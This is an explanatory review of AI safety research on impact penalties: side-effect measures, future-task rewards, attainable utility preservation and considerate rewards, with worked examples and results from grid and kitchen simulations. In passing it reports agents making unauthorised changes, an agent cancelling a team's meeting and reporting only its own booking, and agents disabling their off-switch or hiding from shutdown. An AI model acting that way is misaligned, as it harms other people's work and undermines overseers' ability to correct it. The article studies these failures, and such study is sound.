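# Impact penalties that protect other agents' ability to achieve their goals

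## What an impact penalty is and whose abilities it can protect

An impact penalty is a term that designers add to an artificial agent's reward to reduce it when the agent disturbs things its task does not require it to disturb. AI safety researchers have developed several kinds since the mid-2010s, mostly in small simulated worlds. Some penalties count physical changes, while others measure how much the agent's behaviour reduces what the people and machines around it can do.

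In a simulation from *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022), a robot rewarded only for making a salad in a shared kitchen left the fridge door open, because closing it took an extra step and brought no reward. The remaining food spoiled, and the next person could not cook. When the reward also counted the next cook's prospects, the robot took the extra step to close the door, and the next cook lost nothing. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024), by the same group, moves the example to a student dormitory, where a robot chef should also leave some milk for others and keep allergens away from students with allergies.

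Software agents built on language models already cause similar side effects in office tasks. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), Tan, Sun and colleagues gave 11 models 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Of the runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% also made a change the user had not authorised, such as commenting on an internal ticket when asked only to answer a customer. Ambiguous requests account for much of this, as the rate was 4.1% on the unambiguous tasks. The test measures whether changes were authorised rather than whether they were harmful, but a check of the goal alone would have passed all these runs.

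### States, rewards and values

Most of this research describes the agent's world as a *Markov decision process*, which has a set of states and a set of actions. Each state is a full description of the world at one moment, including details such as whether the fridge is open and which shelf the eggs are on. The process also specifies the probability T(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the reward r(s, a, s′), a number the agent receives for that step. A *policy*, π, is a rule that picks an action in each state, sometimes at random. A *terminal state* is one that the agent cannot leave and in which it receives no further reward. The robot reaches its terminal state when the salad is on the table and the robot has stopped.

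Later rewards usually count for less. The *discount factor* γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much less, because each further step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. The *value function* adds up what an agent can expect from a state onwards under a given policy:

V^π(s) = E[ r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + … ], starting in s and following π

E is the average over all possible random outcomes. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 on the third step adds 10 × 0.81 = 8.1 to the value of the current state. Q^π(s, a) is the same sum for an agent that takes action a first and then follows π, so comparing Q-values shows which action is best now.

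When π is the best possible policy for some reward function, the value function becomes V∗(s). This is the agent's *attainable value*, the most it could get from state s for that goal. V^π can be much lower than V∗. For example, if a cook always makes pasta, V^π is the value of doing that, even if the cook could make a better meal in the same kitchen.

### Putting a price on side effects

Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, define a side effect as any change to the state that a plan causes and the goal did not explicitly prescribe. Side effects can therefore be welcome, trivial or disastrous. A designer could subtract reward for specific bad side effects, but could not list them all. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, give the example of a vase in a robot's path, then add electrical sockets and the walls of the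 room as other things the robot could damage.

A general penalty takes the place of the list. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward for a step as

r(s, a) − β · d(s′, b)

where r is the task reward and s′ is the state after the action. The *baseline* b is the state that serves for comparison, for instance the starting state, or the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. The deviation measure d gives the distance between s′ and b, and β is the price of one unit of deviation. Some methods add a bonus for leaving things intact instead of subtracting a penalty for damage. *Auxiliary reward* covers both.

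Krakovna and colleagues explain β, the weight on the penalty, with a vase and an omelette. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose β is 5, and a broken vase and a few broken eggs each count as a deviation of 1. An agent that walks straight through the vase saves two steps, worth 2, but incurs a penalty of 5, so the detour is better. An agent that breaks eggs for an omelette worth 20 incurs the same penalty and still comes out 15 ahead. A strict rule against irreversible acts would forbid both, however much anyone wanted the omelette. But β has to suit the task, because if it were 25, the best policy would be to make no omelette.

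A working penalty also needs a prediction of what each action will do. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) treats this as a separate problem from choosing a baseline and a measure. Lifting a finger may alter the weather months later, and through it almost anything else, so a penalty can only sensibly cover effects the agent can foresee.

### From changes in the world to losses for someone

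The most obvious choice for d is some physical distance between two states. Amodei and colleagues call the simplest version, distance from the initial state, very naive. It gives the agent a reason to resist every change, including changes that other people make. The result also depends on how the designer describes the world. A spinning fan, for example, is constant under one description and always changing under another. Naiff and Goel repeat an example from earlier work in which an AI's actions slightly unbalance the Earth, and over a billion years the planets drift measurably from their orbits. Measured by the mass displaced, killing every human would have far less impact than this drift.

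Amodei and colleagues describe avoiding side effects as "a proxy for the thing we really care about: avoiding negative externalities". A negative externality is a cost that falls on someone who had no part in the decision. A side effect that everybody welcomes needs no penalty. The proxy is reasonable because people have arranged much of their surroundings to suit themselves, so a random disturbance is more likely to make things worse than better. But a penalty on side effects also discourages harmless changes, and it can miss a small change that badly affects someone.

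A penalty on harm to others requires more than a description of the world before and after the agent acts. The designer also has to specify who the others are and what the world before and after is worth to each of them. Klassen and colleagues give the example of a robot that finishes its job with a screwdriver still in its possession. This may be handy for the robot, but it is a loss for everyone else in the house who needs a screwdriver, and measuring the screwdriver's position won't show which of the two matters. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues thought practical systems were a long way from modelling other agents richly enough for this kind of penalty.

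### Whose value goes into the penalty

The algebra needs little change. Krakovna and colleagues describe a family of deviation measures that compare values instead of physical features:

d(s, b) = Σₓ wₓ · f( Vₓ(b) − Vₓ(s) )

Each x is a source of value, such as one possible goal, and wₓ is its weight. The function f turns a difference in value into a penalty, perhaps by counting losses and ignoring gains. The formula doesn't specify whose value function V is. In the measures that Krakovna's group tested, V belongs to the acting agent, whose behaviour the designer is shaping. Attainable utility preservation likewise penalises changes in the acting agent's own attainable value for a set of auxiliary goals.

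An impact penalty can protect people indirectly by protecting the robot's own abilities. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) argue in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that side effects matter because the agent may have to do something else in the same place later. For example, a robot that breaks a vase can never put flowers in it. Their future-task reward, a bonus for keeping possible later tasks achievable, discourages such breakage without any model of other people. Preserving the robot's abilities will also mostly preserve people's abilities if the robot and the people have similar bodies, needs and access.

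Alamdari and colleagues tested cases without that similarity. In one, cooking leaves peanut traces in the kitchen, and the next cook has an allergy that the robot does not share. A robot whose reward protected only its own future cooking did a one-step clean, which was enough for itself but left the next cook unable to cook at all. A robot whose reward used the next cook's value function spent two steps on disinfecting. In another case, a tall robot could put the salt back on a high shelf, which suited the robot but meant the shorter cook needed an extra step. These are toy kitchens, and the researchers gave the robot a correct value function for the next cook, but the results show that protecting one's own abilities and protecting someone else's are different objectives.

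Protecting others can mean protecting their expected welfare or their ability to reach goals. Their expected welfare is the value they are expected to get, given their actual goals and behavior. A considerate reward, which rewards the acting agent according to the value its final state has for others, usually aims to protect welfare. Protecting their ability to reach goals also covers goals they may never choose. According to Klassen and colleagues, one reason to do this is to preserve other agents' freedom to choose among goals, including goals nobody expects them to pick.

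An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. The robot has finished its dinner and has time for one more job. It can scrub the shared pot (outcome A) or bring the eggs down from the top shelf (outcome B). The next cook can make pasta, which needs the pot, or an omelette, which needs the eggs but not the pot. She cannot reach the top shelf, and she has made pasta every evening for years. A dish is worth 10 minus 1 for each step it takes. Either dish takes two steps when everything is ready, scrubbing the pot adds three, and an impossible dish is worth 0. The robot has a long arm and its own pot, so both dishes are worth 8 to it whatever it does now.

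| What the designer protects | A: clean pot, eggs out of reach | B: dirty pot, eggs in reach | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's own ability, averaged over both dishes | 8 | 8 | no difference |
| The cook's expected welfare, given that she makes pasta | 8 | 5 | A |
| The cook's ability, averaged over both dishes | 4 | 6.5 | B |

The welfare figures depend on the forecast. If the cook wanted an omelette on more than 3 evenings in 11, about 27%, outcome B would also give her higher expected welfare, and at 50% the welfare row would match the ability row. The same sum can therefore measure expected welfare or ability, depending on what the weights mean. Klassen and colleagues allow a weight to be either the probability that someone will pursue a goal or a judgement of how important it is that they could.

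Habits can also create a gap between what a person could achieve and what she does achieve. Suppose the robot moves the eggs to a low cupboard where the cook never looks. Her attainable value hardly changes, because the eggs are still within reach, but she will get no omelette if she keeps searching the old shelf.

I don't expect one answer to suit every kitchen, because there is a tradeoff between protecting welfare and protecting ability. Protecting welfare depends on a forecast of what people want, which may be wrong or out of date. Protecting ability depends less on that forecast, but here the cook has to scrub a pot every evening so that she can make an omelette, even though she may never make one.

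### One agent finishes, then someone else acts

Most of these methods assume two phases. The acting agent carries out its task and stops, and then someone else acts from the state it left behind. Klassen and colleagues illustrate this with roommates who each cook alone, knowing that another will use the kitchen next. In Alamdari and colleagues' version, the others follow fixed policies and begin only once the acting agent has reached a terminal state. The future-task method also has two phases, but the acting agent itself takes on the second task, and nobody resets the world in between. This method allows the second task to start early by treating 1 − γ as the probability that the current task ends at any given step, which is 1% when γ is 0.99.

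The assumption makes the problem much easier because the designer can work out the effect on others from just the state they inherit. There is one learner, everybody else is part of the environment, and nobody needs to negotiate or cooperate.

Turn-taking is a fair description of roommates who cook at different times, successive shifts that use one toolshed, or a cleaning robot that works at night. In these cases, nearly all the harm an agent can do to the next user comes from the condition in which it leaves the shared space. Assuming that other agents' policies are fixed is less realistic, because people react to what they find. For example, a roommate who finds the fridge open twice may start keeping food somewhere else.

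The assumption fails when people and agents work at the same time. An earlier version of *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that takes a tool from the shed and carries it for its whole shift, long after it has stopped needing it. If the agent returns the tool at the end, the final state shows no problem, even though everyone else had to wait all day for the tool. The paper's remedy is to add a share of the others' expected reward to the agent's reward at every step, instead of adding a value at the end. The designer then needs to know the others' reward functions, not just how much each final state is worth to them.

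Software agents' work often overlaps in this way. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) placed agents on machines where another task was already using a resource that the new task needed, such as disk space, a graphics processor or a meeting room. Across 17 models, agents completed their own task but broke the other one in 44.5% of runs. In one run, an agent cancelled a team's recurring meeting to get the room, then reported only that it had booked the room and sent the invitations. Telling agents to leave existing tasks alone made such outcomes less common but did not eliminate them. The researchers built a conflict into every case, so the figure measures how agents handle conflicts, not how often conflicts arise in ordinary use. A penalty on the final state could detect the cancelled meeting, but it could easily miss a job that an agent suspended for an hour and then restarted.

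## Rewarding an agent for keeping future tasks possible

The future-task reward that Krakovna's group proposed in 2020 requires the designer to list possible future tasks instead of possible side effects. The simplest list has one task for each possible state of the world.

### How the agent computes the bonus

Krakovna and colleagues have the agent simulate a second task, which it never actually carries out:

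1. Draw a possible future task i. Each task is to bring the world into one particular goal state, and it pays 1 on arrival and nothing before.
2. Find the number of steps, Nᵢ(s), that the agent would need to get from its present state s to that goal if it acted as well as possible.
3. Score the task as γ to the power of that number. If γ is 0.9, a goal three steps away scores 0.73, and a goal the agent can never reach scores 0.
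4. Repeat this for other tasks, take the average, scale it, and add the result to the reward for the current task.

As a formula, the auxiliary reward is

r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) · V∗ᵢ(s), where V∗ᵢ(s) = E[ γ^Nᵢ(s) ]

V∗ᵢ(s) is the agent's attainable value for task i, and E is again an average over chance. F(i) is the probability of drawing task i. Krakovna and colleagues make every state an equally likely goal, so F(i) is 1 divided by the number of states. The weight β sets how much future tasks count relative to the current one.

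D(s) is 1 if s is a terminal state and otherwise 1 − γ, the assumed chance that the current task ends at that step. This factor also removes an incentive to delay finishing the task. If an agent stays forever in a state where the average score is v, it collects β(1 − γ)v at every step. With discounting, this adds up to βv, the same amount it would get by finishing there.

Real tasks are more complicated than reaching one state, but Krakovna and colleagues expect such simple goals to cover most of them, because an agent that leaves two vases intact can also do a later task that needs both.

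### A vase and four possible tasks

Suppose a robot has to get from a door to a window. The straight path takes two steps but goes through a vase, and the path around it takes four. To keep the sum short, assume there are only four possible future tasks, all equally likely, and that γ is 0.9. The table gives each task's score once the robot is at the window.

| Possible future task | Robot went round | Robot broke the vase |
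|---|---|---|
| Be at the window, vase intact | 1 | 0 |
| Be at the door, vase intact | 0.66 | 0 |
| Be at the window, vase broken | 0.81 | 1 |
| Be at the door, vase broken | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Average | 0.82 | 0.45 |

The intact vase scores higher because the robot can still break it later but can't mend it once it's broken. The sum has no built-in preference for an intact vase, and two of the four tasks even require a broken one. If the robot could glue the pieces together in five steps, the first task would score 0.59 instead of 0 after the vase broke, and the loss would be smaller.

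The robot also collects small bonuses on the way. Suppose completing the task gives a reward of 1. Discounted to the start, the straight path is worth 0.81 + 0.41β and the way round is worth 0.66 + 0.73β, excluding the starting state's bonus, which is the same for both. So the robot goes round the vase if β is above about 0.48. If β is above about 78, it never leaves the door, because the squares in the middle of the room have slightly lower bonuses and the task reward no longer makes up for the difference.

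### Reversibility as a single future task

An older auxiliary reward, the reversibility reward, rewards the agent for being able to return to its starting state. It is the same formula with only one possible task, whose goal is the starting state. In the example, only the second row of the table would count. The robot would score 0.66 for going round the vase and 0 for breaking it, so the reward would still favour going round.

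The reversibility reward stops working when the task itself requires an irreversible step. Suppose the robot's job is to collect a coin at the window, and the coin disappears when the robot takes it. The starting state included the coin, so the robot can't return to that state by either route. Both routes now score 0, and the robot goes straight through the vase. The future-task reward now covers eight possible tasks, four with the coin present and four without. The averages fall to 0.41 for going round and 0.23 for breaking the vase, so going round still scores higher. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a reversibility reward is the same for breaking an egg as for setting the kitchen on fire. If making breakfast requires breaking an egg, the agent loses no additional reward by also starting the fire.

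Newer methods learn from experience which actions an agent can undo, then use a single threshold to decide which ones to allow. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises these methods for leaving the agent unprotected when some irreversible steps are unavoidable.

The future-task reward has a milder version of this weakness. Suppose a room has ten vases, every combination of broken and intact is an equally likely goal, and travel time is ignored. Each breakage halves the number of goals the robot can still reach, so breaking the first vase lowers the reward by 0.5β, but breaking the fifth lowers it by only about 0.03β. A conference reviewer of the paper by Krakovna and colleagues objected that a robot in a museum would need a separate future task for every statue. A uniform list of states covers every statue, but it protects each one less after the robot has broken others. A designer could correct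 this by changing F.

### What the agents did

Krakovna and colleagues tested for side effects in four small grid levels. In Vase, a vase stands on the shortest path to the goal. In Box, a box blocks the way. If the agent takes the shortest path, it pushes the box into a corner, where the box stays stuck. If it takes a slightly longer path, it pushes the box to the right and can still move it afterward. Either way, the agent ends up on the far side of the box, so it can't restore the starting state. The two Soko-coin levels contain two or three coins and the same number of boxes. The agent can reach the coins faster by pushing boxes into positions they can't leave, and the coins disappear when it collects them.

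Every agent used Q-learning, which estimates Q-values by trial and error, and learned its auxiliary reward during the same training. The future-task agents estimated their bonus from a sample of 10 tasks. The researchers tried eight values of β between 0.3 and 1,000. They kept the highest value that still earned the full task reward for exact agents, or at least 90% of it for agents with a learned approximation. They counted side effects over the last 1,000 episodes, when the agents had stopped exploring, and averaged the counts over 10 random seeds for exact agents and 50 for agents with the approximation.

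| Auxiliary reward | Vase | Box | Soko-coin, 2 boxes | Soko-coin, 3 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, learned approximation | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reversibility agent avoided the vase but did no better than an ordinary agent in the other levels, where the task made it impossible to return to the start. Victoria Krakovna said on the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2021) that this points to something real, since irreversibility comes in degrees, though one could call it an artefact of the Box level. A box against a wall can still slide along it, while a box in a corner can't move at all.

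The exact future-task agent caused no side effects wherever it could run, so the approximation's failures in those three levels come from its estimates or its training rather than from the reward itself. The approximation failed more often in the harder levels. It broke 12% of vases and trapped 22% of boxes in Box and 27% and 35% in the two Soko-coin levels. The 12% average probably reflects a few agents that broke the vase every time, rather than a 12% chance for each agent. The reported margins, ±0.05 for Vase and ±0.06 for Box, are what one would expect if 6 of the 50 trained agents always broke the vase and 11 always trapped the box. In that case, a designer who trained one agent would get either a careful one or one that did the damage every time.

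A bonus for keeping tasks possible also gives the agent a reason to stop other people from using things up. Krakovna and colleagues built a second version of the bonus that uses a baseline policy to remove this incentive, and tested it in a level called Sushi. The second version did not change the side-effect results above.

### Learning the values of many tasks at once

An exact calculation needs a value for every pair of present state and goal state, so the number of values grows with the square of the number of states. An environment with 100,000 states needs ten billion values. The exact method ran out of memory on the level with three boxes. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes the same quadratic growth for relative reachability, a closely related penalty.

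The approximation replaces the table with one small neural network, called a universal value function approximator, which estimates the value for any pair of present state and goal. One part of the network turns the present state into five numbers, another does the same for the goal, and the network combines the two lists into a value between 0 and 1. It trains on goals drawn from 100 stored states that the agent has visited. Unlike the table, the network doesn't grow with the number of pairs, but updating the estimate for one pair also changes the estimates for others, sometimes wrongly.

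A larger network might reduce these errors, but there may be limits to how much it can help. In *Theoretical Barriers in Bellman-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne (2025) construct problems that have a simple design but are hard to solve by learning from a sample of states. They extend the result to a method that learns which states can be reached from which others.

Training is another obstacle outside a simulator. The exact agents needed a million episodes on the smaller Soko-coin level, and they learned which actions were irreversible partly by taking them. That is feasible in a simulator, which puts the boxes back after each episode, but a real kitchen has no such reset. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) tested reset-free robot-learning methods in eight simulated manipulation domains. Their performance collapsed as irreversible states became more severe and more common,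 because the agents got permanently stuck.

### Whose future tasks the reward protects

The values in the formula all belong to the acting agent, which suits an agent that will do the next task itself. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) considers a similar case, in which an agent can learn its true objective only after a delay, and gives a theoretical argument that the agent should meanwhile stay able to complete a wide range of plausible objectives.

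The bonus protects other people only to the extent that the agent's abilities are a proxy for theirs. The agent doesn't have to want what they want. For example, a robot that never eats still loses some of its bonus when food spoils, because it can no longer bring about a state with fresh food.

The agent does have to share the other agents' skills and access. Suppose a strong robot leaves a crate in front of a cupboard and could move it again in two steps. With γ at 0.9, tasks that need the cupboard lose only 19% of their score, but a person who can't lift the crate can't use the cupboard at all. Conversely, a robot that can't turn door handles would go out of its way to avoid closing a door that anyone else could open.

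In an example from Alamdari and colleagues, an agent collects a package from a mail room and must leave the only key in one of three places. The nearest is in a room that only two of the five other users can enter. The agent can enter every room, so its own future tasks give it little reason to carry the key further. Similarly, the robot in the same group's kitchen test had no allergy, so its own future tasks gave it little reason to avoid leaving peanut traces.

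*Courteous Anticipation* (Talukder, Phillips and Stein, 2026) measures how much worse a group of robots does when each considers only its own future tasks. The robots shared a simulated building and received tasks one at a time. A "selfish" planner counted the cost of the current task plus the acting robot's own expected future costs, while a "courteous" planner included every robot's expected future costs. In a home where two robots had the same abilities but different chores, courteous planning had 4.5% lower costs than selfish planning and 10.4% lower costs than planning for the current task alone. Selfish planning therefore had about 6% lower costs than planning for the current task alone.

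In a restaurant where only the cook could use the stove and only the cleaner could wash up, the gap between courteous and selfish planning rose to 6.7%. The researchers attribute the increase to the robots' different abilities. But the restaurant also had a third robot and other kinds of task, so the comparison with the home is loose. With just the cook and the cleaner, the gap was 1.6%, smaller than in the home.

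The benefit of courteous planning depended on the penalty for calling for help. A robot that couldn't do a step itself could call on an idle robot, and each call carried a fixed time penalty. With no penalty, selfish and courteous planning performed about equally, at 244 and 246 seconds per task. With a penalty of 300 seconds per call, selfish planning took 399 seconds per task and courteous planning took 352.

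This suggests that the agent's own abilities are a good stand-in for other people's not only when their skills are similar, but also when the agent will help on request. If a household robot stays nearby and fetches the salt whenever someone asks, it does little harm by keeping the salt on a high shelf. This becomes a problem when the robot leaves, or when asking is slow or embarrassing. The robot also can't help with things that people have to do themselves, such as eating a meal.

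### Attempts at a larger scale

In 2021 Krakovna said that researchers had not yet run even basic tests of impact penalties in realistic environments, and no larger test of the future-task reward seems to have followed. The most similar work is in robot planning. In *Anticipatory Planning* (Dhakal, Talukder and Stein, 2023), a robot chooses the plan that minimises the cost of the current task plus the expected cost of one further task. Both costs are in the same units, so the designer has no β to set. A neural network estimates the second cost. In a simple world of coloured blocks, with 20 to 25 possible tasks, this lowered total costs by 5%.

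Talukder, Arnob and Stein (2024) applied the idea to 500 simulated homes and 500 restaurants in *Anticipatory Planning for Performant Long-Lived Robot in Large-Scale Home-Like Environments*. The robot's time fell by 5.38% in the homes, where tasks only involved moving objects and so depended little on one another, and by 31.5% in the restaurants. These results show that a network can estimate how much time future tasks will take in a building full of objects, but they don't measure the damage the robot avoids. The method also requires the robot to know which tasks are likely, whereas Krakovna's group assumed no such knowledge.

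They also found that when the robot could rearrange a home before its first task, the average cost per task dropped from 260.1 to 155.7, a far larger reduction than careful planning achieved on its own. This is less reassuring for a method meant to limit impact, because rewarding a robot for keeping tasks easy also rewards it for reorganising the home to suit itself, which the people who live there may not want.

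Defining goals as exact states causes a problem in the physical world. *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that in a continuous, noisy environment, the chance of hitting a goal precisely approaches zero as the required precision rises. Every task would then score close to 0, whatever the robot did. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna suggested describing states as coarsely as possible while keeping the differences people care about, such as the colour of a vase but not the position of its molecules. She hoped that an agent trained on human tasks would learn such features by itself, but had not tried it. She also doubted that an impact measure could be useful without information about human preferences, which could enter through these features or the weights in F.

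*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that researchers have studied risky actions by language-model agents mostly when evaluating finished models. Some systems add a separate guard while the agent is running, and one such guard blocks actions that are hard to reverse. This kind of guard has the same difficulty as the reversibility reward, because sending an email is irreversible whether or not the user asked the agent to send it.

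## Attainable utility preservation, for one principal and for several

The future-task reward gives an agent a larger bonus the more it can do, so it rewards acquiring tools, keys and influence. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) removes that incentive by penalizing the agent for any change in its abilities, up or down. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner proposed it in *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018), which starts from the idea that a bad impact is a decrease in people's ability to achieve their goals. Turner thought that ability was too complicated to calculate for humanity, so the penalty uses the agent's own abilities as a proxy. AUP assumes that the agent acts on behalf of one person, its *principal*, but Turner later sketched a version for several principals.

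### One decision with numbers

The designer chooses n auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function. For taking action a in state s, the agent receives

R(s, a) − (λ/n) · Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no action) |

R is the task reward. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could get for goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal. The agent only estimates these values, as with future tasks. The weight λ sets how heavily a change is penalized, as β does in other penalties.

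Suppose an office robot has to deliver a parcel, and a crate blocks its way. It can push the crate into a corner, where the crate will stay stuck, or walk round it. It can also take a master key from a hook and cut through the storeroom. The table treats each option as a single action and sets λ to 1. All the numbers are invented.

| | Do nothing | Push the crate | Walk round | Take the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
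| Task reward | 0 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Attainable value: crate at the window | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Attainable value: robot at its charger | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Attainable value: robot in the storeroom | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Attainable value: robot in the locked office | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Average change from doing nothing | 0 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 4 |
| AUP reward | 0 | 3.5 | 3.75 | 2 |
| Reward if only losses count | 0 | 3.5 | 3.75 | 6 |

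Without a penalty, the robot takes the key. AUP makes it walk around the crate instead for any λ between 0.8 and 16. Below 0.8 it pushes the crate or takes the key, and above 16 it stays where it is.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) uses an earlier version of the formula that divides the sum of the changes by the agent's total attainable value after doing nothing, so the penalty is relative to what the agent can already do. The robot's total is 16, so the penalty for pushing the crate would be 6/16 of λ, or 37.5% of it. Dividing by the total keeps the penalty at a similar size in environments where the auxiliary rewards have very different scales.

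### Why gains in ability count as well as losses

The last row of the table shows what happens when the penalty counts only losses. Taking the master key doesn't reduce the robot's own ability to achieve goals, so the robot takes it without penalty, and whoever needed the key next can't use it.

Turner and colleagues give a different reason for penalizing gains as well as losses. An agent that is switched off can achieve nothing, so its attainable value for every auxiliary goal is zero. If people are about to switch it off, hiding from them raises all those values compared with doing nothing. A penalty on losses alone would leave hiding unpenalized, while AUP penalizes it heavily. AUP also penalizes an agent for switching itself off when people would have left it on.

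Because of this symmetry, harmless improvements are also penalized. According to a theorem in Turner's 2018 proposal, an agent can't avoid the penalty altogether and still be useful. Any action that changes the agent's ability to achieve its own goal, compared with doing nothing, must also change its ability to achieve at least one other goal. The proof assumes that the auxiliary goals include every goal a computer could represent, whereas the experiments used at most a few dozen.

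### Tests in five small levels

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five grid levels, each lasting up to 20 steps. The agent got a reward of 1 for completing its task. If it caused the level's side effect, the researchers subtracted 2 from its score, but the agent did not see this penalty. In the crate level, the side effect was pushing a crate into a corner. In the person level, it was bumping into someone pacing across the agent's path. In the off-switch level, it was disabling the agent's own off-switch, which the agent had to do to reach its goal. In the vase level, the agent earned its reward by saving a vase from the end of a conveyor belt, and the side effect was putting the vase back on the belt afterwards. In the pallet level, the side effect was stopping a pallet on its way to a person.

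Each auxiliary goal assigned every state a random reward between 0 and 1, and there were 30 goals by default. Most of the agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the level. The "learned" AUP agent had no model and instead learned by trial and error over 6,000 episodes.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
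| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, learned | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

The losses-only agent disabled its off-switch, as expected from the argument about hiding. The learned agent also failed, because its penalty compared disabling the switch with only one step of inaction. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step on which the agent is still running, and γ is 0.996. The goal's value is 250 if the agent disables the switch at once and 249 if it does nothing for one step and then disables it, so the penalty for disabling it at once is only 1. The planning agent avoided this error by simulating several steps of inaction, during which the shutdown happened.

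Five random goals were enough to protect the crate. If the abilities to achieve different goals were unrelated, the researchers would have expected to need an enormous number of goals before one happened to cover the crate. They concluded that these abilities rise and fall together, so preserving a few arbitrary ones tends to preserve the one that matters.

The person level is weaker evidence of protection for people than it may appear. Bumping into the person removes them from the grid, which changes the states the agent can reach. The agent avoided the person for the same reason it avoided trapping the crate, and the penalty did not measure what the person was trying to do.

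### SafeLife

The grid levels had a few dozen states. Wainwright and Eckersley built a much larger test, SafeLife, from Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), they wrote that AUP needed more research before it could work in large, changing environments.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli took up that problem in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020). Their agent earned rewards for creating grey cells in marked places or for removing red cells. The levels also contained fragile green patterns that had no effect on the reward. The side-effect score measured how much the final arrangement of green cells differed from what it would have been without the agent.

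SafeLife has billions of states, so the researchers couldn't give each one a random reward. They trained AUP in three stages:

1. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what was on the screen into a single number.
2. That number became the only auxiliary reward, and another network spent a million steps learning how much of it the agent could get after each action.
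3. The agent trained on its actual task for 3.9 million steps, while λ rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

The table compares the result with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Task reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, few green cells | 27.8% | slightly higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |
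| Create grey cells, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Create grey cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% |

An agent with a simpler penalty, on every cell that differed from its starting state, did less damage than the AUP agent in the second and third tasks but also earned less reward. It usually earned no reward in the last task, where the level kept changing by itself. AUP gave only small penalties for changes the agent could easily reverse, such as moving a box.

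These results depended on the levels. On the first task, the AUP agent's side effects were 27.8% of the ordinary agent's in the main experiment, but just over half when the researchers repeated the same settings on newly generated levels. They tested agents on the levels used for training, and side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels. Using four or eight auxiliary goals instead of one made the results worse, the opposite of the pattern in the small grids, and Turner and colleagues could not explain why. With a large enough λ, the agent stopped moving.

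They also expected AUP to miss effects far from the agent that didn't change its auxiliary values. SafeLife, as they used it, contained no other agents with goals, so their results concern damage to objects rather than losses to other agents.

### Later work

Two later papers give AUP a theoretical basis or a place in a larger design. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, by Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, treats side effects as a problem of *delayed specification*, in which the agent learns its true objective late. If a person reveals the objective with probability p at each step, the best policy until then is the one that maximises

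(1 − p) · R̄(s) + p · E[ V∗(s) ]

where R̄ is the average of the candidate reward functions and E[V∗] is the agent's average attainable value across them. Future rewards count for slightly less than usual, with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. If every state is an equally likely goal, this is approximately the future-task reward.

The formula doesn't support AUP's penalty on gains, because a higher V∗ always increases the total. The paper warns that an agent that maximises its own abilities may stop people from correcting it. It doesn't derive AUP as a solution, and it describes the choice between penalising losses and penalising all changes as more of an art than a science.

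The researchers also tested how well AUP prepares an agent for a new objective. They let agents act for 10 steps, then revealed one of 1,000 random objectives and calculated how well each agent could still achieve it. In the crate level, the AUP agent did better on 78% of the objectives than an agent without a penalty. In the person level, it did better on only 49%, and the researchers didn't know why the two levels differed.

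Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses a version of AUP in an agent that is *corrigible*, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown. The design has five separate rewards, weighted so that each takes priority over those below it:

1. waiting for a person's approval before acting
2. keeping the off-switch working
3. telling the truth
4. a low AUP penalty
5. the task

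The AUP penalty compares the agent's beliefs before and after an action, because the agent may not be able to see the whole state. For each auxiliary function, such as one that scores whether the off-switch works, the agent calculates the expected value under each set of beliefs. The penalty is the average difference. In the one-step version, these functions score states directly, so the penalty measures attainable value only if the designer chooses functions that measure it.

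Nayebi proves that the best policy in a one-step game always waits for approval and never misleads the person. Another theorem, for agents that act over many steps and create other agents, limits the probability of a violation when the five rewards are learned with small errors. But the proof that people benefit overall assumes that the overseer switches the agent off whenever continuing would be worse in expectation. In this design, AUP is a backup for an attentive overseer, and a bystander without access to the switch depends on the overseer to notice the harm.

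### Does limiting the agent's power protect everyone else?

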